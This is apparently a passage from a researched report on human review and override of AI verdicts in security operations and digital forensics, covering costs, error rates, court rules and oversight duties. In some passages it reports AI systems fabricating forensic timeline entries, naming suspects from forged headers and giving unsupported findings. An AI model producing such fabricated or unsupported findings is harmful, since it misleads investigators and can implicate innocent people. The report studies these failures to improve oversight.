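The middle figure comes from *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (SANS Institute, 2026), a paper sponsored by a company whose product it features. The paper credits the figure to the 2025 edition of an annual SOC survey run by SANS, a security training organisation. The published report of that survey, *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), doesn't include the figure, which may come from unpublished answers. The latest report, *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), is based on 444 responses and doesn't give such a figure either.

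The other two surveys come from companies that have an interest in the problem looking serious. Different definitions of "investigated" could also explain much of the gap. According to TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026), the average organisation in Crogl's study receives 4,330 alerts a day and has seven people to handle them, who investigate 37%, or about 1,600. If all seven spent an eight-hour shift every day only on these investigations, they would have about two minutes for each alert. Some of the investigations must therefore be very brief, or cover many alerts at once.

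Ndichu and colleagues describe analysts coping with the volume of alerts by reading only those the software rates as severe, or by suppressing whole categories. Reading only the severe alerts helps if the ratings are good. But if the software gives an attack a low rating, nobody reads the alert, so human review can't correct the mistake.

Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) reports that 60% of respondents to the Prophet Security survey said an alert nobody had investigated later became a serious incident. The headline's claim that "many" ignored alerts become incidents doesn't follow, because the 60% is a share of respondents, not of alerts. An organisation that receives 4,330 alerts a day and ignores 28% of them ignores about 440,000 a year, and a single serious incident among those would be enough for a respondent to answer yes. The result suggests that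 ignoring alerts causes some serious misses, but it can't show how many of them a person would have recognised in time.

SOCs' own statistics don't fill this gap. In Crowley's 2026 survey, the most common performance measure was the number of incidents handled, which 70% of respondents used. A SOC that dismissed more real attacks could report fewer incidents and appear to have faced fewer attacks. Crowley also found that 79% of respondents use AI tools but only 36% have made them a defined part of their SOC's work. The others may have no record of which verdicts an AI influenced, which would make it hard to trace a missed attack to an AI tool.

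### Where the attack got through

Breach investigations can trace a miss to a particular step. The best-known example is the 2013 attack on Target, a US retail chain, in which criminals installed malware to steal customers' card details. According to a summary by Alahmadi and colleagues, Target had installed a $1.6 million FireEye malware detector months before the attack. The detector found the malware and raised an alarm. Target's SOC in Bangalore escalated the alarm to the SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action.

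The detector, the first triage and the escalation all worked, but the response failed. It is unclear whether the Minneapolis team judged the alarm false or never gave it proper attention. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that frequent false alarms may have made the team sceptical. The distinction matters because better evidence might correct a wrong judgement, whereas a team that doesn't properly consider an alert needs more time or a clearer rule about who has to act.

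FireEye's software could also have deleted the malicious file automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off. A fully automated system might have done better than the hybrid one in this case, although the attackers could have tried again with different malware. The account also gives no estimate of how many harmless files the software would have deleted with the function on. Alahmadi and colleagues say that most SOCs avoid automatic responses because false alarms could lead the software to disrupt the business.

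At Target, two teams reviewed positive verdicts in sequence. Each extra review can remove false positives, but it also gives people another chance to drop a real attack. If each team acts on 90% of the real alerts it receives, only 81% get through both. If each also passes on 5% of false alarms, and the two teams judge independently, only 0.25% of false alarms get through. In this example, the second review removes most of the remaining false positives but almost doubles the share of real attacks lost, from 10% to 19%.

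More careful review of alerts might have prevented the failure at Target and shortened the delay in the Illinois database break-in, where alerts kept arriving for hours before an analyst recognised the attack. But it couldn't have helped with the four Illinois attacks that raised no alert. People discovered some of those by noticing something wrong themselves, not by verifying alerts. In Crowley's 2026 survey, 77% of respondents said that reports from users trigger a response from their SOC, and 78% said that automated SIEM alerts do.

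### What breach reports leave out

Breach reports include dismissed alerts only when the dismissal turned out badly, because when an analyst correctly dismisses a harmless alert, there is no breach to investigate. The ignored alarm at Target is therefore not enough to conclude that people are the weak point.

Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts in a year, 20 of them real. Its analysts confirm 90% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones, as in the earlier calculations, so they dismiss two real attacks and about 9,480 false alarms. If both attacks cause breaches, investigators will find two dismissals, both wrong. Across the year, only about one dismissal in 4,700 is wrong. Breach reports will also leave out the 18 attacks that the analysts confirmed, assuming the SOC stopped them in time.

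Two breach reports aren't enough to judge how good a SOC's analysts are. They could come from a SOC where analysts caught 90% of the flagged attacks, or from one that received only two real alerts all year and dismissed both.

Hindsight adds to the problem because investigators know which alert mattered and can read it with the rest of the attack in view, while the analyst may have seen it among hundreds of similar alerts. Investigators might reasonably call the dismissal a mistake, but escalating every similar alert could have produced thousands of false positives, which they have no reason to count when reporting on a single breach.

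Interviews probably have the opposite bias. Analysts know about the attacks they caught and the false alarms they cleared, but seldom hear about the attacks they wrongly dismissed. This may partly explain why 14 of the 20 people in the 2022 survey believed that analysts catch what software misses, and only one disagreed. They could all be right about the attacks they remember and still not know whether their checking reduces misses overall.

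A SOC could get better evidence by keeping a short record of every attack it confirms, including those it stopped, so that it doesn't judge its analysts only by their failures. For each attack, it would note whether the detector raised an alert, what the first analyst decided, whether anyone escalated the alert and how long the response took. After 100 attacks, the SOC could calculate what share of the flagged ones its analysts had first dismissed. It would still have to look separately for attacks that nobody had discovered.

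## Human checking of AI findings in digital forensics

Analysts triage an alert to decide whether anyone needs to act on it. Forensic examiners usually start later and have to establish what happened, such as which files an intruder copied, when, and from which account. *XAI-CF* (Alam and Altiparmak, 2024) defines digital forensics as the use of scientific methods to gather and analyse evidence from computers and similar devices for criminal or other investigations. Opposing lawyers may question a finding years later, so the examiner has to preserve the original data, document each step and tie each finding to a record that someone else could check.

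These requirements change what counts as an error. An alert gets one of two verdicts, but an examiner can also report that the evidence doesn't settle the question, and sometimes that is the only correct answer. Some machines don't record successful logins, for example, so the lack of a login entry is no evidence that nobody logged in. A true finding can also be unusable because no surviving record supports it.

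There is no obvious way to calculate a false positive rate for a disk examination, because nobody can list everything harmless that an examiner might have wrongly reported. Precision still makes sense as the share of reported findings that are right, but recall makes sense only when someone knows what was there to find, usually because they planted it.

### Where the claim about hybrid systems comes from

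Sudhakaran and Kshetri write that hybrid and assisted systems reduce both false positives and false negatives in forensics. They attribute this claim to *Artificial Intelligence in Digital Forensics: A Review of Cyber-Attack Detection Models and Frameworks*, a 2025 review in the *Journal of Information Systems Engineering and Management*. In their summary, the review divides systems into fully automated, hybrid and assisted ones, and adds that hybrid and assisted systems tend to be easier to defend legally.

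Sudhakaran and Kshetri give no error rates from the review, and their reference to it lists no authors, volume or page numbers. They relay an argument that errors should fall because people check the findings. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the same argument would apply to the phishing trial, where checking the agent's malicious verdicts removed false positives and added false negatives. The summary also combines legal defensibility with accuracy, and evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the other.

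They also cite Fakiha's *Enhancing Cyber Forensics with AI and Machine Learning* (2023) to support the view that final judgements still depend on human experts. Fakiha surveyed 426 investigators and security experts, studied one case at a consulting company and watched one of the company's experts work on another case using traditional methods. One survey question asked people to rate the benefit of AI to forensic investigation from 1 ("extremely insignificant") to 10 ("highly beneficial"), so the scale had no option for people who thought it did harm. A survey like this can show that practitioners value AI, but not how often a person corrects the software's mistakes.

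### Five scenarios with ChatGPT

In their own comparison, Sudhakaran and Kshetri gave ChatGPT five forensic tasks. Researchers in their laboratory at the Florida Institute of Technology checked the answers and described how a human investigator handled the same evidence. Sudhakaran and Kshetri then described a hybrid version of each task, in which ChatGPT did the first pass and a person validated the results.

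| Task | ChatGPT alone | ChatGPT's part in the hybrid version |
|---|---|---|
| Find malware in copies of computers' memory | Flagged harmless system processes | Listed suspicious items |
| Identify an attacker from email headers | Named people on the basis of forged headers | Pointed out signs of forgery |
| Reconstruct a timeline from incomplete phone memory | Invented activity to fill the gaps | Proposed a timeline and flagged the gaps |
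| Decide whether a video is real | Judged a deepfake authentic | Gave a probability |
| Find insider threats in device logs | Flagged legitimate maintenance after hours | Flagged unusual logins and access |

The failures in the middle column are believable, and some would be serious in a real case. An invented timeline entry could place a suspect at a keyboard without evidence. Email senders can forge parts of the header, so a name there may belong to somebody innocent. The human investigators marked the gaps in the timeline and reported that the headers couldn't identify the attacker. ChatGPT gave definite answers in both cases, although its instructions may have encouraged that. The prompt included an instruction to "determine the attacker's identity" from the headers, which implies that this is possible.

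The paper's conclusion refers to quantifying error rates, but the paper reports none for ChatGPT, the investigators or the hybrid. The memory task, which used ten infected and ten clean memory dumps, would have been the easiest to score. ChatGPT's 15-page report flagged several harmless items as malicious, but the paper doesn't give the number of clean dumps it flagged or infected dumps it missed. Even a perfect hybrid score on these dumps would have been weak evidence, because a method that misses a quarter of infections would still catch all ten about 6% of the time.

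The table also shows that ChatGPT, when working alone, invented activity to fill gaps in the timeline and named an attacker. In the hybrid version, it flagged the gaps and only pointed out signs of forgery. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from giving ChatGPT a more modest task, which could have worked just as well without a reviewer.

The people were also unlikely to lose this comparison, because the laboratory's researchers both supplied the human analysis and judged ChatGPT's answers. The paper records no human mistakes. In the insider-threat task, the investigators consulted work schedules and support tickets, while the description of ChatGPT's input mentions only device logs. This task mostly shows that the tickets were useful, and an agent with access to them might also have recognised the maintenance work.

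In the hybrid versions of the memory and insider-threat tasks, people reviewed only what ChatGPT had flagged, so they couldn't recover an infection it had missed. The deepfake case is the only clear example of a person correcting a miss, and there the investigator examined the video separately with several tools. Sudhakaran and Kshetri describe their deepfake analysis as minimal.

### Correct findings without evidence

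Human reviewers in forensics have to check whether the evidence supports a finding, as well as whether the finding is correct. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a language model's finding was correct but unsupported by the evidence the model had. The study used logs of AI agents working at a simulated bank. In each of 64 cases, a model had to find the earlier records containing a value the agent later used, such as an account number, and identify which of those records the agent had cited as its source.

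In one case, an agent read a bill containing an account number and then sent money to that account, citing "in-3" as its reason. The test gave the model the text of the bill, the transfer and the citation. One version also included a table showing that "in-3" referred to the bill. Without the table, the label might have referred to something else, so the correct response was that the evidence was insufficient. Sonnet, one of the two models tested, answered in both versions that the agent had cited the bill. This was true both times, but only the version with the table had enough evidence to support it.

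Sonnet located the value correctly in all 64 cases. In 28 of them, it needed the missing table to answer the question about the citation, but it gave an unsupported answer in 26 of those 28. Of these 26 answers, 22 matched the complete record.

An examiner who reviewed the 26 answers for plausibility would probably accept most of them, including some of the wrong ones. If the examiner insisted on evidence instead, they would reject all 26, of which four were false and 22 true. A lead that is right 85% of the time is well worth following for a SOC trying to contain an intruder, but in court it would be a guess. Strict review can therefore make a report more defensible but leave out most of the true findings it could have contained.

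Keeping better records avoids this trade-off. When Yun and colleagues supplied the table, both models gave more answers that the evidence supported. A program that applied fixed rules to the same records also handled the task correctly, so that step may not need a language model or a person. If the table was missing, a second examiner wouldn't help, because they would have to guess too. Yun and colleagues likewise point out that agreement between readers can't make up for a missing record.

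The test used exact text matches in simulated logs and involved no human examiners, so it doesn't show how many of the unsupported answers a person would have noticed.

### Tests of forensic agents

Newer agents search the evidence themselves and often include a component that challenges their findings. SANS Institute's *SANS Names the Five Winners of Find Evil!* (2026) reports on a competition in which 90 incident responders ran 1,775 tests on 123 agents. The announcement describes fabrication as "effectively ruled out". Almost all the agents also blocked attempts to alter the systems under investigation, but this doesn't prevent an agent from misreading the evidence.

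The announcement gives accuracy figures for only a few of the agents. FindEvil, one of the five winners, had 98.6% recall on 552 attacks, or about eight misses, but the announcement doesn't give its false positives. Another winner, Protocol SIFT++, had perfect precision and recall on a practice case called M57. The answer key for that case is public, so the answers may have been in the training data for the agent's language model.

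Agents that corrected themselves impressed the judges most. Protocol SIFT++ includes a "Skeptic" that reruns forensic tools to try to disprove the agent's findings, and one judge saw it withdraw a claim that it had found a rootkit, malware that hides its presence. The second-placed agent, TRUDI, received an incident briefing with planted indicators of an attack. It searched for them, found none and rejected the briefing.

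TRUDI was right to do so in that test, but the inference is risky. In ALERT-BENCH, agents often dismissed real attacks because a search had returned nothing. Someone checking TRUDI's work would need to know whether the search would have found the indicators if they had been there. One way to find out is to run the same search on data known to contain them.

The responders in this competition were testing the agents. The announcement doesn't compare the agents' reports before and after human correction, so it doesn't show what human review adds. Other tests have the same limitation. Even the best model made many mistakes on the incident questions set by Jajodia and colleagues, but the test had no reviewers to correct them. *SIR-Bench* scores whether an agent finds new evidence as well as whether it reaches the right verdict, because an agent can get the verdict right by repeating what was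 in the alert. Blackard (2026) writes in *From Alert to Evidence* that the usefulness of language models in forensics and incident triage is still uncertain, and that investigations usually need more than a static summary.

Some of the checking doesn't need a person. *DFIR AI Primer How to Combat Hallucinations*, a guide from the forensic software vendor Cyber Triage, suggests automatically looking up every item an AI mentions, by its file path or time, to confirm that it exists in the original data. That would catch a timeline entry with no matching record. It wouldn't catch a real entry that the AI had misinterpreted, and the guide suggests that a person or a second language model should check for those. It also wouldn't reveal a trace that the AI had never mentioned.

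### Whether the examiner is an independent check

Forensic examiners also disagree with one another when no AI is involved. In a 2021 experiment, Sunde and Dror gave 53 digital forensic examiners the same evidence. The examiners reached different results, and contextual information about the case swayed them. Whether an examiner verifies a finding therefore depends on which examiner checks it and what they knew beforehand.

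An AI's finding can influence how an examiner reads the evidence. An examiner who has just read that a suspect installed malware at 14:02 will naturally start with the records from that time, and may read ambiguous ones as confirmation. If the examiner then agrees with the AI, the report contains two opinions, but the examiner's depends partly on the AI's.

Automation bias can lead an examiner to accept a wrong finding or to overlook something the software missed. The second error may be the greater danger in forensics, because an examiner who receives a report with 12 findings can check each of them but has no particular reason to look for others.

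Liu and Gao summarise research showing that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone. In forensics, the ease of checking depends on the type of error. If the AI cites a log entry for each finding, an examiner can check the finding quickly by looking up the entry. But to confirm that the report omits nothing important, the examiner has to search the evidence again, which is most of the original job. AI reports that cite their evidence well should therefore help examiners much more with removing false findings than with recovering missing ones. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction on forensic examiners.

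A hypothetical example shows why the order of work matters. Suppose an AI reports 100 findings, 20 of them false. One examiner analyses the evidence before reading the report and accepts two of the false findings. Another reads the report first and accepts ten. If both accept all 80 true findings, 98% of the first examiner's final findings are correct, compared with 89% of the second's, even though both could truthfully testify that they had checked every finding.

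According to research that Liu and Gao summarise, people rely less on AI when they decide before seeing its recommendation. Few laboratories could examine every device twice, but they could have a second examiner check the findings that matter most. A colleague could ask this examiner "When did this program first run?" instead of "Can you confirm that it first ran at 14:02?", and record the answer before showing them the AI's report. To look for things the AI missed, the colleague would have to ask a broader question, such as "What ran on this machine that afternoon?"

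Examiners still need some context, though. In the insider-threat scenario, the schedules and support tickets allowed people to recognise legitimate maintenance. A sensible compromise is to give the examiner the facts needed to interpret the records, such as the maintenance schedule, but withhold conclusions, whether from other people or the AI, until the examiner has reached their own.

### Court rules on AI evidence

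US federal courts have no special rule for AI evidence. If an expert witness relies on AI, the ordinary rule on expert testimony, Rule 702, applies. The side presenting the evidence must show that it is based on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and that the expert applied those methods reliably. It is less clear which rule applies when AI output is presented without an expert. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces an abstract in which law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. Bellin says no evidence rule squarely prevents this.

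Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same reliability requirements to AI output presented without an expert, but it is not in force. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the rule for comment, and the comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026. On 7 May 2026, the committee revised the draft but decided not to put it forward for the time being, and planned to consult technology experts in the autumn (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

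Commentators disagreed on whether the rule was needed. According to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), the American Bar Association called it redundant because the existing rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis. Furman reports that many commentators, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, said parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

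LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* describes a symposium scheduled for October 2026 on whether proposed FRE 707 is necessary. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, so the rule may never take effect.

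The revised draft still indicates what a court might want to know. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the court could accept other proof, and the accompanying note gives the example of convincing validation tests and studies that show a low error rate. The note also suggests considering whether those tests resembled the case at hand, whether independent bodies have evaluated the system, what records it keeps and whether anyone can reproduce its output.

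The draft does not require a person to check the individual finding. An expert could accurately explain a tool that is wrong 2% of the time, and the finding in court could still be one of its errors. An examiner could also correctly confirm a finding that the court then excludes because nobody has shown that the method is reliable. A hybrid system might therefore be easier to defend because a person can testify about it, even if that person's review did not make its findings more accurate.

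The emphasis on validation also means that describing hybrid review wouldn't be enough. Sudhakaran and Kshetri recommend human oversight partly to make evidence easier to admit, but their scenarios include none of the error rates that the draft's note mentions.

### The EU's human oversight duty

*Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act classifies AI for forensic and law-enforcement use as high-risk and therefore requires human control of it. This category concerns the work of law-enforcement authorities, so it wouldn't normally cover a company investigating a break-in on its own network. Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025. When the duty applies to a particular tool therefore depends on the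 final timetable and on how the police use the tool.

Under the Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and disregard or reverse its output. These are sensible conditions for good review, but the oversight duty sets no error rate for reviewers to meet, and a reviewer could have the authority to reverse every finding without ever using it.

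A defence lawyer might ask such a reviewer how many AI findings they had rejected. The number alone wouldn't show how carefully they had checked, because a reviewer who accepted all of the last 200 might have had an excellent tool or might have barely looked. A laboratory could find out by running a reliance drill, in which it plants false findings in practice cases. If its examiners caught 18 of 20, their catch rate would be 90%, with a rough 95% interval from 70% to 97%. The laboratory should also delete some true findings from the practice reports and count how many the examiners restore, because an examiner who is very good at catching false findings could still be bad at noticing missing ones.

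## What review and override cost

Drills, second examiners and repeated searches take time that a team could spend on other work. Checking also delays the response to an attack, and reviewers sometimes pass false alarms on to senior staff or dismiss real attacks by mistake. Over the years, relying on software may also weaken the skills reviewers need. Researchers have measured some of these drawbacks but only guessed at others.

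### Minutes per check

There is no standard way to measure how much work an alert takes. When Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026) built a cost model of a SOC in *From Hype to ROI*, they found that most industry figures give elapsed time, which includes waiting. They instead used estimates from their own experience, which senior practitioners reviewed: 10 minutes of work for a low-severity alert, 30 for a medium one and 60 for a high one. Documentation takes up 30% of that time in their model.

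Measured review times are shorter for simpler tasks. The students in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* took 15.6 seconds per alert when half the alerts were false and 21.4 seconds when 86% were. The analysts in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* took about two minutes per email, averaging 50.5 minutes for all 25 emails with the agent's verdicts and 56.9 minutes without them. In a user study in *SherAgent* (2026), which describes a tool for tracing attacks, people needed 10 to 20 minutes to triage and investigate one high-severity alert. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* gives a survey average of about 75 minutes per investigation, but the company sells software that shortens investigations.

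Casoria and colleagues estimate that a junior analyst in the United States costs an employer $59.40 an hour, including benefits and payroll taxes. At a rounded rate of $60 an hour, the times convert to the following costs.

| Task | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified travel alert | 16–21 seconds | $0.26–0.36 |
| Reported phishing email | About 2 minutes | $2 |
| High-severity alert | 10–20 minutes | $10–20 |
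| Full investigation, vendor survey | About 75 minutes | $75 |

The time it takes to check an alert varies by a factor of more than 200, depending on what the check includes. Even ten minutes per alert is too much for many teams. SANS calculates that an organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 full-time analysts to spend that long on each one.

Published figures in forensics mostly describe the wait for an examination. The Arkansas Department of Public Safety's *ASCL BOOSTS DIGITAL FORENSICS CAPACITY, CUTS WAIT TIMES* (2026) reports that the state laboratory's turnaround for mobile devices fell from 667 days in 2023 to 479 in 2025 and about 70 in 2026. The department credits extra staff and better workflow, so devices probably spent most of the 667 days in a queue.

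Backlogs also differ greatly between British police forces. Computer Weekly found through freedom of information requests that Greater Manchester Police had 1,349 devices waiting and the City of London Police had 76. ThreatCluster's automated news summary, *Backlog in Digital Forensics Delays Criminal Cases in Scotland* (2026), reports that nearly 8,000 devices were waiting in Scotland in May 2026.

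None of these figures measures the time examiners spend checking findings. The Scottish Police Authority's *quality assurance and technical assurance team resource* (2025) reports that Police Scotland had five people working on quality and technical assurance in 2025, and planned to record that year how long their audits and any corrections took.

### Delay before containment

A two-minute check can delay a response for much longer, because the alert first has to wait for an analyst. *AI SOC Statistics* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports an average wait of 56 minutes, from a Prophet Security survey of nearly 300 security leaders. Kohgadai compares this with a figure from the security company CrowdStrike, which found that criminal intruders take an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they enter to another. The comparison is rough because the 56 minutes covers all kinds of alerts, including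 minor ones that analysts may sensibly leave until later.

A simple queueing model shows where the wait comes from. Suppose alerts arrive at random and one analyst handles them in order. If a check takes $s$ minutes on average, with exponentially distributed times, and the analyst is busy for a share $\rho$ of the shift, the average time from alert to verdict is

$$W = \frac{s}{1-\rho}.$$

If each check takes two minutes, the delay $W$ is 10 minutes for an analyst who is busy 80% of the time and 40 minutes for one who is busy 95% of the time. If software closed 82% of the alerts, the second analyst would be busy only 17% of the time, and the delay would fall to about 2.4 minutes. Reducing the number of alerts people have to check can therefore save much more time than making each check faster.

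Software can triage alerts much faster than human reviewers. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested language models on alerts from a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure and measured median triage times of 0.9 to 6 seconds per alert.

An hour's delay could determine whether ransomware spreads, but it matters much less in a slow intrusion. Wei and colleagues cite a 2025 IBM figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach.

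A SOC can avoid some of the delay by having software isolate a laptop immediately and an analyst release it later if the alert was false. If the employee waits 56 minutes for that release, they lose most of an hour's work to each false alarm. Far more work is lost if the isolated machine is a server that many people use.

### A day of 1,000 alerts

Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts a day. If analysts paid $60 an hour spend two minutes on each alert, review takes about 33 hours of work and costs about $2,000 a day.

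Tsegai and colleagues report that their agent, AIDA, cost $0.109 per alert and passed 18.4% of alerts on to analysts. Running it on all 1,000 alerts would cost $109, and having people check the 184 it passed on would cost $368, for a total of $477.

The two-minute figure comes from phishing emails, while AIDA's cost and escalation rate come from recorded network and computer alerts. Nobody has compared the two arrangements on the same alerts. The two-minute figure also excludes documentation, because analysts in the phishing trial only had to select an answer. If documentation takes up 30% of the total time, as Casoria and colleagues assume, a check takes 2.9 minutes and full review costs about $2,860.

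The comparison should also include errors. About 180 of every 1,000 alerts in AIDA's test came from an attack. We again assume that analysts confirm 90% of real alerts and 5% of false ones, whichever alerts they check.

| Who decides | Computing and review | Real alerts missed | False alarms left |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, on every alert | $2,000 | 18 | 41 |
| AIDA, then people on what it flags | $477 | 23 | Fewer than 1 |
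| AIDA alone | $109 | 6 | 10 |

Adding AIDA before human review saves $1,523 a day but loses about five more real alerts, so full human review is cheaper if each missed alert costs more than about $300.

False alarms that reach senior staff raise the break-even cost of a miss. Each one costs $13 if a mid-level analyst spends ten minutes on it at $78 an hour, the rate that Casoria and colleagues use. Full review sends senior staff about 40 more false alarms, which adds roughly $530 and raises the break-even cost to about $400. If the first reviewers escalated 25% of false alarms, roughly the students' rate, the senior staff's time would cost about $2,700, more than the first review.

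The threshold is also much higher when attacks are rare. If only 1% of the alerts were real and its error rates stayed the same, AIDA would pass on about 21 alerts a day. The total cost would fall to about $150, and the extra misses to about one every three and a half days. Excluding senior time, full review would then be cheaper only if a missed alert cost more than about $6,600.

That amount is small compared with the average cost of a US data breach, which Casoria and colleagues put at $10.22 million. Full review would be worthwhile if even one in about 1,500 missed alerts led to a breach of that size. But most missed alerts don't lead to a breach, especially when the same attack triggers many alerts and any one of them could reveal it. Whether full review is worthwhile therefore depends far more on the probability that a missed alert leads to a breach, which SOCs seldom know, than on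 the analyst's hourly wage.

If the shorter queue helped analysts catch 93% of real alerts instead of 90%, they would make up for AIDA's misses, and full review would not be cheaper whatever price was put on a missed alert. But a worse agent could easily cost more than it saved. Direct-Prompt, the simplest agent in the same test, cost about $0.016 per alert and flagged fewer alerts. With human review, the total would be $233, and about 84 real alerts would be missed. Choosing it over AIDA would save $244, or $4 for each of the roughly 61 additional real alerts missed.

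AIDA alone does better than full human review in every column of the table, but its accuracy comes mainly from repetitive scanning alerts, and the analysts' accuracy is an assumption. A SOC would also have to account for the disruption from acting on ten false alarms a day, which could be small if the response is to lock accounts and very large if it is to disconnect servers.

Another way to limit misses is to decide in advance which alerts software may never close. In Canale's simulation, a language model removed 90% of the false positives it received but also wrongly closed 31–44% of the attacks. Canale then added fixed rules that sent the riskiest alerts, including 80% of the detected attacks, directly to analysts. The model closed none of the 25 remaining attacks in three simulated environments, but it closed four attacks in three new ones. Analysts had more to read under these rules,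 but less than if they had reviewed every alert.

### When the software only assists

Assistance can also cost more time than it saves. Casoria and colleagues assume that an analyst with a language model finishes a task in 75% of the usual time if the model is right. If the model is wrong, the analyst loses that time and then has to do the whole task by hand, which takes 175% of the usual time. With accuracy $E$, the expected time is

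$$0.75E + 1.75(1-E) = 1.75 - E.$$

The model therefore saves labour only if it is right more than 75% of the time. At 92% accuracy it reduces labour by 17%, and at 58% it increases labour by 17%.

The calculation assumes that analysts notice every wrong answer, but in the phishing trial they accepted almost half of the planted wrong verdicts. Accepting a wrong answer makes the analyst look faster, because the records don't include the time needed to redo the task.

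Casoria and colleagues also consider full automation, and estimate how many extra breaches it could cause before it stopped saving money. For their most accurate model, the limit is about one average US breach every seven years. A SOC could run such a system for several years without a breach and still not know whether its rate of extra breaches was below that limit.

### Overriding a forensic finding

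In a SOC, an override may take one click. A forensic examiner has to be able to defend it later, perhaps in court, so it needs more work. Suppose an AI report says that a malicious program first ran at 14:02, but the examiner thinks 14:02 is when someone copied the file. A careful override could go as follows:

1. The examiner writes down the exact disagreement and keeps the AI's original report, with the version of the tool that produced it.
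2. The examiner repeats the analysis on a copy of the evidence with a second tool. The second tool should read the records in a different way, since two tools that share the same code could make the same mistake.
3. A second examiner answers the question without seeing either earlier answer, because examiners can influence one another.
4. The examiner records the decision, the evidence for it and the reason the AI was wrong. If the evidence doesn't settle the question, the record should state that.
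5. The examiner corrects the finding and everything in the report that depended on it, keeps the old version, and tells anyone who has already received it.

The last step, rechecking earlier reports, can take the most time. If the tool misread one kind of timestamp, it may have made the same mistake in other cases. Rechecking 40 reports at half an hour each would take 20 hours.

No study seems to have timed these steps. Sudhakaran and Kshetri mention the workload of reviewing and overriding AI output, and the investigator in their deepfake scenario used several tools, but they give no times. A four-hour override would cost about $400 at the rate of about $100 an hour that Casoria and colleagues use for senior SOC analysts. Accepting the finding might take five minutes. In a busy laboratory, that difference would give examiners a strong reason to agree with the software, even if nobody intends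 it.

Sometimes the second tool and second examiner will show that the AI was right. These checks are still worth the time, because without them the first examiner would have replaced a correct finding with a wrong one.

### Cost and blame for each direction of override

Overriding an "attack" verdict usually saves work immediately, while overriding a "harmless" verdict creates it.

| | Changing "attack" to "harmless" | Changing "harmless" to "attack" |
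|---|---|---|
| Immediate work | Close the alert | Open an investigation |
| Cost if the override is wrong | A real attack continues | Colleagues investigate harmless activity |
| What the log shows afterwards | A person dismissed a correct warning | A person raised a false alarm |
| Cost if nobody corrects a wrong verdict | The response disrupts legitimate work | A real attack continues |

A missed attack does the same damage whether the analyst dismissed a correct warning or accepted a wrong "harmless" verdict. But the analyst will probably take more blame for dismissing the warning, because the log shows that the software was right. An analyst who accepted the wrong verdict can point to the software's mistake.

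Fear of blame could therefore lead people to accept too many of the software's verdicts, whether it flags activity or clears it. They would let false alarms stand to avoid dismissing a real attack, and they would not check for attacks the software had cleared, because checking takes work and they could put part of the blame on the software. This could plausibly explain some over-reliance, but nobody seems to have measured how blame affects alert overrides. The phishing trial penalised misses more heavily than false positives, but its analysts had no reputation or job at stake.

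A manager could reduce the imbalance by judging an override on the evidence available at the time, not only on how it turned out. Recording a short reason for accepting the riskiest "harmless" verdicts would also help, because agreeing would then take some work too.

### Whether overrides help

As with forensic reviewers, a low override rate doesn't show how carefully people are checking. A high rate can mean they are catching many mistakes or making many. Tsegai and colleagues' tests of automated reviewers, which all reviewed verdicts on the same 1,247 alerts, show how misleading the override rate can be.

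| Reviewer | Verdicts changed | Changes that were right | Effect on total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA's Judge | 31 (2.5%) | 31 | 31 fewer |
| Self-Refine | 95 (7.6%) | 16 | 63 more |
| Chain-of-Verification | 157 (12.6%) | 25 | 107 more |

Only the reviewer that made the fewest changes helped. With two possible verdicts, if a reviewer makes $N$ overrides and a share $p$ of them are right, the number of errors falls by $N(2p-1)$, so review reduces total errors only when more than half of the overrides are right. A SOC should calculate $p$ separately for overrides from benign to attack and from attack to benign, because catching one missed attack may be worth many extra false alarms. Tsegai and colleagues leave the effect of AIDA's records on human review effort and overrides to future work.

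$p$ is harder to measure when an analyst changes "attack" to "harmless", because the alert closes and nobody may look at it again. A change from "harmless" to "attack" leads to an investigation, which usually shows whether the analyst was right. A SOC that counts only the overrides whose outcome it knows will therefore miss many of the most dangerous mistakes, so it also needs to audit a sample of the alerts that analysts closed as harmless.

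$p$ does not measure how many wrong verdicts reviewers accepted. A reviewer who makes one correct override and misses 50 other errors has a $p$ of 100%. Auditing the accepted verdicts can find those errors.

In the phishing trial, checking 100 flagged emails would take about 4.3 hours and remove nine false positives, or about 28 minutes each. Checking 400 cleared emails would take about 12 hours and catch 11 attacks, or just over an hour each. But checking the flagged emails would also add about ten missed attacks, and checking the cleared emails would add about 53 false positives. A SOC has to weigh these new errors against the corrections when deciding where to direct its reviewers' time.

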